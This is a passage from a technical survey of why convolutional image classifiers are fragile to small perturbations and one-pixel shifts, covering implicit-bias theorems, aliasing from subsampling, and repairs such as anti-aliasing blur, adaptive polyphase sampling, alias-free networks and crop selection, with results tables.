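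- With L layers, the quantity is the sum of the Fourier coefficients' sizes, each raised to the power 2/L. For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which need not be the minimum.

The difference arises because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients. At each frequency, the sensitivity of a network with L layers is the product of L coefficients, one from each layer. Gradient descent on these networks tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For L factors whose product has size z, the sum of squares is smallest when each factor has size z^(1/L), which gives a total of L·z^(2/L).

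For example, the coefficient pairs (1.41, 0) and (1, 1) have the same L2 length, but their penalties are 2.8 and 4 with two layers, and 4.8 and 8 with four. Concentrating the sensitivity on one frequency gives a lower penalty, and the relative reduction grows with depth. In a fully connected network, both pairs have the same penalty, because it depends only on the L2 length of β.

The fully connected network attains the largest possible L2 margin on the training set, so the convolutional network's L2 margin can be no larger. The two-layer convolutional network instead maximizes the margin in a norm that measures a perturbation by its strongest single frequency. Its L2 margin can be smaller even without shift invariance, since the final fully connected layer lets the output depend on position.

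The theorems assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. They don't establish whether the favoured frequencies are high or low, which depends on the data. Gunasekar and colleagues also left open the case of small filters, which most CNNs use.

### Why small filters respond to fine detail

The usual argument about small filters rests on the Fourier uncertainty principle, which states that a signal cannot be narrow in both space and frequency. A filter with only a few weights, or taps, must therefore respond to a wide range of frequencies.

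Take a circular row of 32 pixels. A filter with 32 equal taps averages the whole row. It passes the mean and blocks the other 31 frequencies completely. A filter with three equal taps averages each pixel with its two neighbours, and its response to a wave with k cycles per row is

(1 + 2 cos(2πk/32))/3.

The response is 1 for the mean, 0.99 for a wave with one cycle and −1/3 for the finest pattern, in which bright and dark pixels alternate. About 29% of this filter's energy (its squared response summed over frequencies) lies outside the nine lowest of the 32 frequencies. No other choice of three weights can confine the response to those nine, because three adjacent taps can block at most two of the 32 frequencies.

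The principle alone does not explain a preference for high frequencies, because it applies equally to high and low ones. Reversing the sign of every second tap turns the three-tap average into a detector of fine detail with a mirror-image response, which leaks into the low frequencies as much as the average leaks into the high ones. A 32-tap filter can also respond to only the finest pattern. Narrow filters cannot respond to only a small band of frequencies, so they make a network more sensitive to detail when wider filters trained on the same images would have learned broad patterns.

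In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result for linear convolutional networks, that reducing the size of every filter concentrates more of the energy of the network's overall weights in high frequencies. The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU, for which they rely on experiments.

The proof has a gap even for linear networks. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives the proof in two steps. The first applies the uncertainty principle to a single filter to get a minimum for the share of energy at high frequencies. This minimum cannot fall as the filter narrows, but the actual share need not rise, because a wider filter may already be far above its own minimum.

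The second step extends the claim to a stack of filters. It assumes that the low-frequency share of the whole stack is at most the product of the shares of its filters, which is not true in general. On a circular row of four pixels, the filters (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1) each have half their energy in the mean and half at other frequencies, so the assumption would allow the stack at most a quarter of its energy in the mean. But applying both filters in succession adds up all four pixels, which puts all of the stack's energy in the mean.

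The theoretical case is weaker than the theorem suggests because a deep network can isolate low frequencies by combining several small filters, even though a single one cannot. Whether trained CNNs rely on fine detail has to be tested by experiment, and the experiments of Caro and colleagues suggest that those with small filters often do.

Reliance on fine detail also would not make a CNN especially vulnerable to small patches. A spatially small filter does not imply a spatially small perturbation, because weight sharing applies the filter across the whole image, and a high-frequency perturbation usually covers the whole image too. The uncertainty principle supports this, since a pattern made of only a few frequencies must spread out in space.

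Suppose a linear classifier's weights form a checkerboard of equal positive and negative values across a CIFAR-10 image, the finest pattern the image can hold. The gradient then has the same size everywhere, so a 4×4 patch contains 1/64 of the squared gradient, and a change confined to that patch needs 8 times the L2 norm of an unrestricted change to reach the decision boundary. A faint checkerboard over the whole image would also move the score much further than a single-pixel change of the same L2 norm, even though the single-pixel change contains every frequency equally and a network tuned to fine detail will respond to it.

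### Input size

A third explanation for nearby decision boundaries is the number of values in an image. Suppose an attacker may change each of d values by at most ε, and a linear unit has weights of typical size w. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all the changes move the output in the same direction, by a total of about εdw. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in 2014. They assumed that w stays the same as d grows, so the total change in output grows in proportion to d.

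*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected the rate. Standard initialization shrinks a unit's weights as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that its output keeps the same typical size. The damage therefore grows as εd/√d = ε√d.

They extended this result from one unit to deep ReLU networks with random initial weights, including CNNs with or without strides. The L2 norm of a score's gradient does not depend on the input dimension d, while its L1 norm grows as √d. Because the L1 and L-infinity norms are dual, the L-infinity change needed to close a fixed score gap shrinks as 1/√d. The L2 change needed stays the same, but it shrinks relative to the L2 norm of a typical image, which grows with d.

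Going from 32×32 to 256×256 pixels multiplies d by 64 and √d by 8. In a random network, a change spread over the whole image can therefore be one-eighth as strong and still reach the boundary.

For a patch with a fixed number of pixels, the effect is reversed. Each gradient entry shrinks as 1/√d while the number of entries in the patch stays the same, so a 4×4 patch in the larger image needs a change eight times as large in each value. If the patch instead covers a fixed fraction of the image, the change needed in each value falls by a factor of eight, as it does for the whole image. Input size therefore helps explain why faint, widespread changes work, but not why altering a few pixels would.

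The effect is also not specific to convolution, since fully connected networks follow the same law. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe it as almost independent of the architecture. Their theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It also assumes random weights in every layer, which excludes average pooling because its weights are fixed. Replacing strided layers with average pooling made the gradients smaller.

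Other proofs trace the effect of input size to the data. If images filled a high-dimensional sphere or cube fairly evenly, any way of dividing it into a few sizeable classes would leave most points close to a different class. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs do not fill the space in this way. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, and extra resolution should make an image easier to classify. Singla and colleagues found, in a simple synthetic example, that extra dimensions reduced robustness only when they reduced the margin between the classes.

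### Random networks and trained networks

Several proofs show that random networks have nearby decision boundaries. For example, if a linear classifier has d random weights with variance 1/d, its score for an image x is typically about ‖x‖/√d and its gradient has a length of about 1. The distance to the boundary is therefore about ‖x‖/√d, which is a small fraction of the image's length when d is large.

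Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, recounts how a series of papers established this rate, ‖x‖/√d, for fully connected networks. Daniely and Shacham proved it in 2020 for ReLU networks of fixed depth whose layers become narrower. (Singla and colleagues quote the Daniely and Shacham rate as ‖x‖/d, but Daniely gives ‖x‖/√d, which matches the linear case.) Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri replaced the narrowing requirement with a much milder one and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Montanari and Wu removed the restriction on width.

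Daniely's own theorems cover convolutional networks. One requires only that the first layer be a random convolution and that all activation functions be odd, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x). There can be any number of later layers, of any width. The other covers ReLU networks of fixed depth with random weights in every layer.

The input has a list of d channel values at each position, and the proof applies the same rotation to every list. This has the same effect as rotating the random filters, and rotated filters are just as probable as the original ones. With odd activations, half of all rotated inputs have a score of at least zero and half have a score of at most zero. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to both halves, so the original input almost certainly has a neighbour whose score has a different sign. The perturbation that produces this neighbour rotates the channels at every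 position, so it is not confined to a patch.

In these theorems, d is the number of channels per position, not the number of pixels. A colour photograph has only three channels, which makes the bound uninformative because, for any probability above zero, its upper limit on the perturbation's length is at least 2.7 times the length of the image. With 1,000 channels, the bound guarantees, with 95% probability, a perturbation at most 34% as long as the input. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem, described in the previous section, is more relevant to photographs because its bound improves as the number of pixels grows.

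Such results show that a nearby boundary does not require learned features or unusual data, since random weights are enough. Training changes both the score gap and the gradient, and the distance to the boundary depends on their ratio, so these results cannot show that the boundary stays close after training. An untrained network's labels are also arbitrary, so crossing its boundary is not an error in any useful sense.

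Training can greatly increase the distance to the decision boundary, as the example of the white and black dots shows. For 28×28 images, the boundary of a linear classifier with random weights is typically about 1/28 from a dot. The trained shift-invariant CNN in the previous section had a boundary about as close, but the trained fully connected network's boundary was about 28 times farther away.

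There is some direct evidence that the effect of input size persists after ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying pixels. At each size, they trained CNNs with very similar structures and the same number of parameters. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable.

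This growth was avoidable, because the enlarged images contained no new information. A network that first averaged each block of copied pixels and then applied the original classifier would have the same L1 gradient at every size. Ordinary training did not produce such a network. As training progressed, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap increased with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may return to something like their random initial behaviour away from the training examples.

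Daniely also cites two proofs, one by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir and one by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks. For deeper networks the evidence is mainly experimental, and it shows that the training method matters. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used adversarial training on the enlarged images, vulnerability grew less with input size as they allowed larger perturbations, and this growth had almost disappeared by the point where accuracy began to fall.

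## Shift tests: why moving an image by one pixel changes the answer

The theorems about shift invariance and the margin assume a classifier that gives every circular shift of an image the same label. Most CNNs do not do this, because they subsample. In the eight-pixel example of the first section, with a stride of 2, the response to the same bright spot was either zero or full strength, depending on the spot's position. Azulay and Weiss traced label changes in trained networks to subsampling. They worked out when it is harmless and measured how often it changes the label.

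### When subsampling is harmless

Under the sampling theorem, regularly spaced samples determine a row of numbers if there are more than two samples per cycle of the shortest wave in the row. With a stride of 2, this condition requires every wave in a feature map to be more than four positions long. Shorter waves alias, which means that after subsampling they look the same as longer ones.

The finest wave a row can hold alternates between 1 and −1. A stride of 2 keeps only the 1s or only the −1s, so the wave becomes a constant, and global average pooling counts it as part of the mean. Let S be the sum of all values in the map, and let A be the sum at even positions minus the sum at odd positions. The subsampled map then adds up to

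(S + A)/2 or (S − A)/2,

depending on which half of the positions it keeps. Moving the image by one pixel swaps the two results. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, derive the same relation with Fourier transforms.

Suppose a detector outputs 1 when a part of an object is exactly at the centre of its receptive field and 0 otherwise. Then S is 1 and A is either 1 or −1, so the subsampled map sums to 1 or 0. Blurring the map with the filter (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) before subsampling spreads the response over three positions. The stride then keeps either the 1/2 or the two 1/4s, and the sum is 1/2 either way. The same blur works for any feature map because it cancels the alternating wave (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0), which makes A zero.

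Azulay and Weiss give a general condition, which extends a 1992 result by Simoncelli, Freeman, Adelson and Heeger. A feature map r is shiftable if its value at any position x can be interpolated from its values at the sampled positions xᵢ:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation function. By the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable if it contains no wave too fine for the stride. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

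Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the sum of B and is the same for every sample. The sum over the samples is thus a fixed fraction of the sum over the full map. The full sum does not change when the image moves, so global pooling of a shiftable map is invariant, even though the individual samples change.

The three-tap blur does not make every map shiftable. It removes the alternating wave but leaves a wave with a period of three positions at a quarter of its original height. This is enough when the network subsamples the map once and then averages it, but deep networks subsample several times and apply ReLU in between.

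Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, tracked how a VGG network with five max-pooling layers loses shift equivariance. Before the first subsampling, the feature maps moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only for shifts that were multiples of two pixels, and each later subsampling doubled that number. After the fifth, the shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels in each direction, so the feature maps are certain to move exactly with the image for only one shift in 1,024.

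### One-pixel tests on trained networks

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks. VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 came from the software library Keras, and VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 from its rival PyTorch. The test used 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and four ways of changing an image by one pixel:

- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it to the network's input size, then repeat with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
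- Black background: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black 224×224 background, then move it by one pixel.
- Filled background: do the same, but fill the background with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
- Rescaling: leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

In the worst combinations of network and protocol, close to 30% of the predicted labels changed. These combinations used small photographs on a background, which look unlike the training images. With crops, which resemble the training images, the three PyTorch networks changed 6% to 7% of their labels. The weights mattered as well as the architecture. The Keras version of ResNet-50 changed 14% of its labels with crops and 29% on a black background, compared with 6% and 20% for the PyTorch version.

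Azulay and Weiss also measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class moved, because some of these changes could come from near-ties between two classes. For the PyTorch networks, it moved by an average of about 4 percentage points with crops and 6 to 9 points on a black background, much more than is needed to flip a near-tie.

To find where the sensitivity arises, Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the feature maps of intermediate layers. After a one-pixel shift, classifiers attached to early layers changed their label in fewer than 5% of cases, and the rate rose with depth. This fits the sampling explanation, but deeper layers also differ in other ways, such as the number of nonlinear operations before them. Removing the subsampling is a more direct test. They trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached an accuracy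 of about 80%, but only the network without subsampling kept every label when the image moved. Removing subsampling takes a lot of computation for large images, because every layer must process the image at full resolution.

### Why training on shifted images is not enough

Training normally includes random crops, so these networks were as likely to be trained on a photograph shifted by one pixel as on the original. In principle, they could have learned filters that blur enough to prevent aliasing. Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks instead learned to be stable on images like those in the training set, because the training loss penalizes errors only on those images.

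ImageNet photographs are strongly biased in how they frame their subjects. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can label these correctly under small shifts but still be unstable when the terrier is small and in the corner of a garden. Azulay and Weiss tested embedded photographs of different sizes. Shifting the photograph changed about 10% of labels at sizes close to the network's expected input size, and about 30% for the newer networks at sizes near 100 pixels.

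They then scored each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using ResNet-50 features. With ordinary crops, the share of labels that changed was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical. Unusual images also tend to get less confident predictions, which could by itself make their labels easier to change. Confidence predicted sensitivity, but apparently less well than similarity to the training images did.

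Chaman and Dokmanić found the same limit with a simpler test. They trained a ResNet-18 on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images and measured its shift consistency, the share of images that keep their label after a random shift. It was 97.8% on ordinary test images but 84.9% on the same images turned upside down.

The architecture is part of the obstacle. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out that a filter needs at least two taps to blur, because a single tap scales all frequencies equally. ResNets contain shortcut connections that subsample with 1×1 filters, so training cannot turn those filters into a blur. Earlier layers could still learn to supply smoother feature maps, but they would have to discard fine detail that the rest of the network may need.

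### Realistic shifts of newer models

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the one-pixel test on newer models, using realistic shifts. They resized each photograph to 256×256 pixels, cropped it to a 224×224 frame, and then moved the frame by one pixel, so that one column of pixels left the picture and another entered. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stays visible in every possible frame.

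The shift tests measured failure in two ways. Random shifts show how often an ordinary small movement changes the output. A worst-case search tries every allowed shift and counts the image as a failure if any of them changes the output, so its failure rate is at least as high.

Shifman and Weiss also checked both the label and the representation, which is the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes before the final classification. Many applications reuse this list for other tasks. To test whether it had changed in any important way, they used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. They counted the representation as changed if the most similar picture was different after the shift.

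The table gives the percentage of images whose output changed under a realistic shift of one pixel. ConvNeXt-L is a large version of the modernized CNN mentioned earlier. OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images, are vision transformers.

| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst case | Representation, random shift | Representation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
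| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The 5.5% for ResNet-50 is close to the 6% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version with crops. The best of the newer models more than halved this rate. With 1,000 test images, the gap between ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 is only a few images. A very large training set was not enough to lower the rate, since OpenCLIP's labels changed at least as often as ResNet-50's. Letting the search move the frame by up to nine pixels raised the share of images whose label changed to 30% for ResNet-50 and 16% for DINOv2.

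Representations look much less stable than labels, partly because the retrieval test is strict. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the query image, so a tiny change in the representation can swap the top two. The 37.6% for DINOv2 may therefore include images whose representations moved only slightly, but it still means that a search engine built on DINOv2 could return a different best match for a photograph taken from an imperceptibly different angle.

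### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Early CNNs used average pooling, which blurs, but max pooling largely replaced it because it gave better accuracy. Zhang showed that a network can blur and still keep the accuracy of max pooling if the blur comes after max pooling takes the maximum and before it subsamples.

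With circular padding, ordinary max pooling turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. If the row moves by one pixel, the result is 1 1 1 1, which doubles the sum. Applying the three-tap blur after taking the maximum at every position, and before subsampling, gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original row and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. These results are more alike, and both sum to 3. For a strided convolution, Zhang convolves at every position, applies ReLU, blurs and then subsamples.

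On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted images gave two random circular shifts of an image the same label 88.1% of the time. The three-tap blur raised this to 93.9%, and a seven-tap blur to 98.1%. Training on shifted images raised the unblurred network to 96.6% and the network with the seven-tap blur to 98.8%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, blurring raised the rate of matching labels by at most 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

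Blurring improves consistency but cannot guarantee it, because nonlinear operations follow the blur. In the detector example, the blurred and subsampled map contains either a single 1/2 or two 1/4s. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each value and applies ReLU. The 1/2 becomes 0.2, while both 1/4s become 0, so the sum again depends on the object's position. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a five-tap blur. In a purely linear network, blurring the input strongly enough once would prevent all later aliasing, but ReLU keeps creating new fine detail.

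*Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that its downsampling method is shift-equivariant and that Zhang's is not. But Chaman and Dokmanić show that the problem remains even with an ideal blur filter, which removes every wave too fine for the stride. The two subsampled maps still contain different numbers, and ReLU cuts them off at different points.

When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred ImageNet networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels for small photographs placed on a background. With ordinary crops, it changed up to 20% of labels for the least typical images. The blurred networks were less sensitive to shifts than the originals, but their sensitivity still depended in the same way on how typical an image was.

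Vasconcelos and colleagues also question where Zhang puts the blur. Fine detail created by ReLU does no harm until the next subsampling, so blurring straight after ReLU can discard useful information too early. They blur immediately before subsampling, and only where the network's own filters are too small to learn to blur. With fewer and smaller blur filters, their networks were more accurate than Zhang's on ordinary images and on images unlike the training set.

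### Choosing positions by their content

A stride of 2 can keep either the even or the odd rows of an image, and either the even or the odd columns, so there are four possible grids. Ordinary networks always keep the same grid. Moving the image by one pixel moves its content to a different grid, so the network discards different values. Adaptive polyphase sampling, the method of Chaman and Dokmanić, compares the four grids and keeps the one with the largest L2 norm.

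In the detector example, one of the two grids contains the response of 1 and the other contains only zeros. The rule picks the grid with the 1, so the sum is always 1. The network keeps the same values before and after the shift, apart from their position, and ReLU treats them identically. This is an advantage over blurring, which makes the two maps similar but not equal.

With circular padding and global average pooling, the network is exactly invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts, whatever its weights. Its consistency was 100% even before training, and also on the upside-down CIFAR-10 images. For a ResNet-18 trained without shifted images, consistency on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 100% and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. With a five-tap blur, consistency was 87.9%.

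The proof requires one grid to have a strictly larger norm than the others. Ties affected only 2 and 10 of the 50,000 test images in the networks that combined adaptive sampling with a blur. The feature maps must also have an even number of rows and columns, because a stride of 2 does not divide an odd length evenly when the map wraps around. With 30×30 images, which produce odd-sized maps inside the network, consistency fell to 98.1%.

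*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) presents a layer that uses the position of the largest value in a feature map as the centre. The layer describes the map as a combination of Gaussian-Hermite functions, which are waves that fade out away from the centre, and rebuilds a smaller map from that description. If the input moves, the centre moves with it, so the smaller map stays identical instead of shifting. The fading waves also smooth the map, which reduces aliasing.

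On CIFAR-10, this method and adaptive sampling both reached 100% consistency in all four ResNets that Singh and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, consistency was 84.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 90.5% for one with blurring, and 100% for both exact methods. The Gaussian-Hermite network was slightly more accurate than the one with adaptive sampling (77.9% versus 77.1%). Both methods took roughly ten times as long as max pooling in a timing test of the downsampling step.

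Singh and colleagues describe their layer as invariant to arbitrary shifts, but their proof covers only circular shifts by whole pixels and assumes a unique largest value. Adaptive sampling is also limited to circular, whole-pixel shifts. A moving camera rarely shifts the scene by a whole number of pixels, and the pixels that leave one edge of the image never reappear at the opposite edge.

### Half-pixel shifts and alias-free networks

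Shifting a digital image by half a pixel means drawing the smoothest curve through the existing values and reading off new values halfway between them. For a long row with a single 1, ideal interpolation gives two neighbouring values of about 0.64, with smaller positive and negative ripples on both sides. The values at the even positions are now a mirror image of those at the odd positions, and each set sums to 1/2. Adaptive sampling therefore gives a sum of 1 for every whole-pixel shift of the original row and 1/2 for every half-pixel shift. Neither set matches the even or odd set of the original row, so choosing between them cannot restore the original answer.

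Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (*Alias-Free Convnets*, 2023) designed a CNN that is also invariant to fractional shifts. They treat each feature map as samples of a continuous signal and require every layer to act as if it worked on that signal directly. Before subsampling, the network uses a Fourier transform to remove all waves too fine for the smaller grid to represent. Its normalization step divides the values at all positions by the same number, because a separate divisor for each position would create new fine detail.

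The nonlinear operation is the hard part because ReLU produces arbitrarily fine waves, so no finite number of positions can represent its output exactly. Michaeli and colleagues replace it with a quadratic polynomial, which at most doubles the highest frequency. The network first interpolates extra positions so it can represent the new waves, then applies the polynomial, removes the waves too fine for the original number of positions, and returns to that number.

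The extra positions are necessary for polynomials in general. After ideal blurring and subsampling, the sum of the squared values does not depend on the shift. Chaman and Dokmanić state that this holds for any whole power, but it fails for cubes. The rows (1, −1/2, −1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, −1) are samples of the same wave, taken half a position apart. The squares in each row sum to 1.5, but the cubes sum to 0.75 in the first row and −0.75 in the second.

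In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) compared the two kinds of guarantee. They used a very small version (Nano) and a larger version (Small) of XCiT, a vision transformer that includes convolutional layers. For each size, they trained an unmodified network, one with adaptive sampling and one with alias-free layers. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images whose predicted label changed after a random circular shift.

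| Network | Accuracy | Labels changed, whole-pixel shift | Labels changed, half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, unmodified | 70.4 | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Small, unmodified | 82.0 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Adaptive sampling thus eliminated failures on whole-pixel shifts but left well over half of those on half-pixel shifts. A worst-case search over 169 shifts in half-pixel steps overstated its robustness. Shifts that differ by whole pixels give this network the same output, so the search effectively tested only four different inputs. Even so, the accuracy of the Nano network with adaptive sampling fell from 68.4% to 62.9%, while the alias-free Nano's accuracy fell by only one point.

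The alias-free networks in the table are not exactly invariant, because Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and only filtered its output. When polynomials replaced GELU throughout, the Nano network kept its label in 99.7% of whole-pixel and 99.6% of half-pixel shifts, but its accuracy fell to 65.8%. The alias-free layers also raised the Small network's training time from 69 hours to 487 on eight graphics processors, compared with 98 hours for adaptive sampling.

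### What realistic shifts still break

No useful classifier can be exactly invariant to realistic shifts. If a frame moves one pixel at a time across a wide panorama, from a dog at the left end to a cat at the right, each step is a realistic shift. A classifier that tells the dog from the cat must change its label at some step, so a repair can at best make such changes rare. Circular shifts avoid this problem because they bring no new content into the frame.

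Trained networks change their labels far more often than this argument requires. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that small differences at the border grow and spread from layer to layer, which can destroy invariance even without subsampling. The content-based methods are also vulnerable to new pixels, which can change the chosen grid or become the new centre.

Adaptive sampling no longer guaranteed perfect consistency when Chaman and Dokmanić used ordinary zero padding and moved CIFAR-10 images within a black border. Consistency fell from 100% to between 92.5% and 95.2%, depending on the network. The unmodified networks scored lower, between 88.9% and 91.4%. Adding a five-tap blur to adaptive sampling raised its range to between 94.1% and 96.3%.

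Shifman and Weiss tested the alias-free CNN of Michaeli and colleagues with realistic one-pixel shifts. They also proposed a repair called crop selection, which leaves the network unchanged. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of a given size, and only the crop with the highest score is passed to the network. The formula only has to pick the same crop after the image has moved, so it doesn't need to find the object, and a random filter is enough.

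The guarantee follows from counting crops. Let an image have m possible crop positions along each side, and let it move by at most Δ pixels in each direction. The image and all its shifted versions together contain (m + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (m − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the crop with the highest score is one of these shared crops, every version selects it and the output cannot change. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop, the share of images that withstand every allowed shift is at least

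((m − 2Δ)/(m + 2Δ))².

Choosing 140×140 crops from a 224×224 image gives m = 85. The guaranteed share is then (83/87)², or 91%, for a one-pixel shift and 42% for a nine-pixel shift. Smaller crops raise the guaranteed share but lower accuracy, because the network gets less of the image.

The next table shows the percentage of outputs that changed under realistic one-pixel shifts. The alias-free network builds on ConvNeXt-T, a small CNN. In the crop-selection row, the method uses DINOv2 and scores crops with a "Mexican hat" filter, which gives higher scores to compact regions that stand out from their surroundings.

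| Model | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst case | Representation, random shift | Representation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 40.8 |
| Alias-free CNN | 74.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

The alias-free design removed about three quarters of ConvNeXt-T's failures under realistic shifts, even though its proof does not cover such shifts. Michaeli and Soudry found a similar benefit in their transformer, which stayed more accurate than the unmodified and adaptive versions when a worst-case search moved the frame by up to six pixels. Preventing aliasing therefore helps with real camera movement, but one pixel of new scenery could still change the best match for a tenth of the images.

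Crop selection did better still and needed no retraining, but it lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 1.7 points. It also failed much less often than the guaranteed maximum, because a good network often gives the same answer for two different crops. For circular shifts, Shifman and Weiss let the crops wrap around the edges, so every whole-pixel shift produces the same set of crops and consistency is exactly 100%. Neither version's guarantee covers fractional shifts, because they change the pixel values used to compute the scores. The advantage of crop selection also shrinks as shifts get larger. With shifts of up to nine pixels, a worst-case search changed 10.6% of labels with crop selection and 15.8% without it.

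## Experiments that vary invariance, filter size and aliasing

Blurring, adaptive sampling and crop selection make a network's labels more stable when an image moves. Several research groups have tested whether invariance also brings the decision boundary closer to the image. Few of their experiments vary invariance alone, and the results are mixed.

### Turning a fully connected network into a CNN

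Singla and colleagues varied invariance by changing only the amount of circular padding. They trained eight networks on MNIST, which contains 28×28 images of handwritten digits. Each network has one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one place, so the layer is a fully connected layer with 1,000 units. Each pixel of padding gives the filter one more position in each direction. With 27 pixels, the filter is applied at every position once, and averaging over the positions makes the network exactly shift-invariant. The number of weights is the same in all eight networks.

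| Padding (pixels) | Positions per filter | Shift consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 18.1 |
| 8 | 81 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 169 | 21.7 |
| 16 | 289 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 441 | 38.4 |
| 24 | 625 | 71.5 |
| 28 | 841 | 97.8 |

(The last network probably falls short of 100% because 28 pixels is one more than necessary, so the average counts one row and one column of positions twice.)

Singla and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD under L2 and L-infinity limits of various sizes. The more invariant networks were less robust. The number of weights and the filter size were constant, so neither can explain this. But the choice of data favoured the less invariant networks. MNIST digits are centred, so the position of a stroke is useful evidence, and an invariant network cannot use it.

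Less controlled comparisons gave similar results. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant CNNs on unaltered images and more accurate under attack. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ResNets were more accurate than fully connected networks on unaltered images but less accurate under strong attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early CNN that ends in fully connected layers, was the least consistent under shifts (78%, compared with more than 85% for the others) and the most robust. AlexNet differs from newer CNNs in many other ways, so this result is weak evidence about invariance.

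The attack on these real datasets took only ten steps from a single random starting point, so it could have missed some adversarial perturbations and made the networks look more robust than they are. This would bias the comparison only if the attack missed more perturbations on fully connected networks than on CNNs, which could happen if the gradients of the fully connected networks were less useful for finding them. A stronger test would use many more steps and starting points, add an attack that needs no gradients, and check that strengthening the attack further no longer lowers accuracy.

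### Data on which invariance helps

Singla and colleagues also built two artificial datasets of one-dimensional signals of 2,000 values each. In the first, each class consists of n random vectors, all at right angles to one another. The second contains sine and cosine waves, divided into two classes by whether their number of cycles is odd or even. The table gives the average L2 length of the change that flipped the label.

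| Data and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, CNN | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, CNN | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shift-invariant CNN was less robust than the fully connected network on random vectors but more robust on waves. The shifted copies of a single random vector span all 2,000 dimensions, so the shifted copies of the two classes occupy the same space. By contrast, a shifted wave is always a combination of the sine and the cosine with the same number of cycles, so shifting adds no new dimensions and the two classes of waves remain at right angles.

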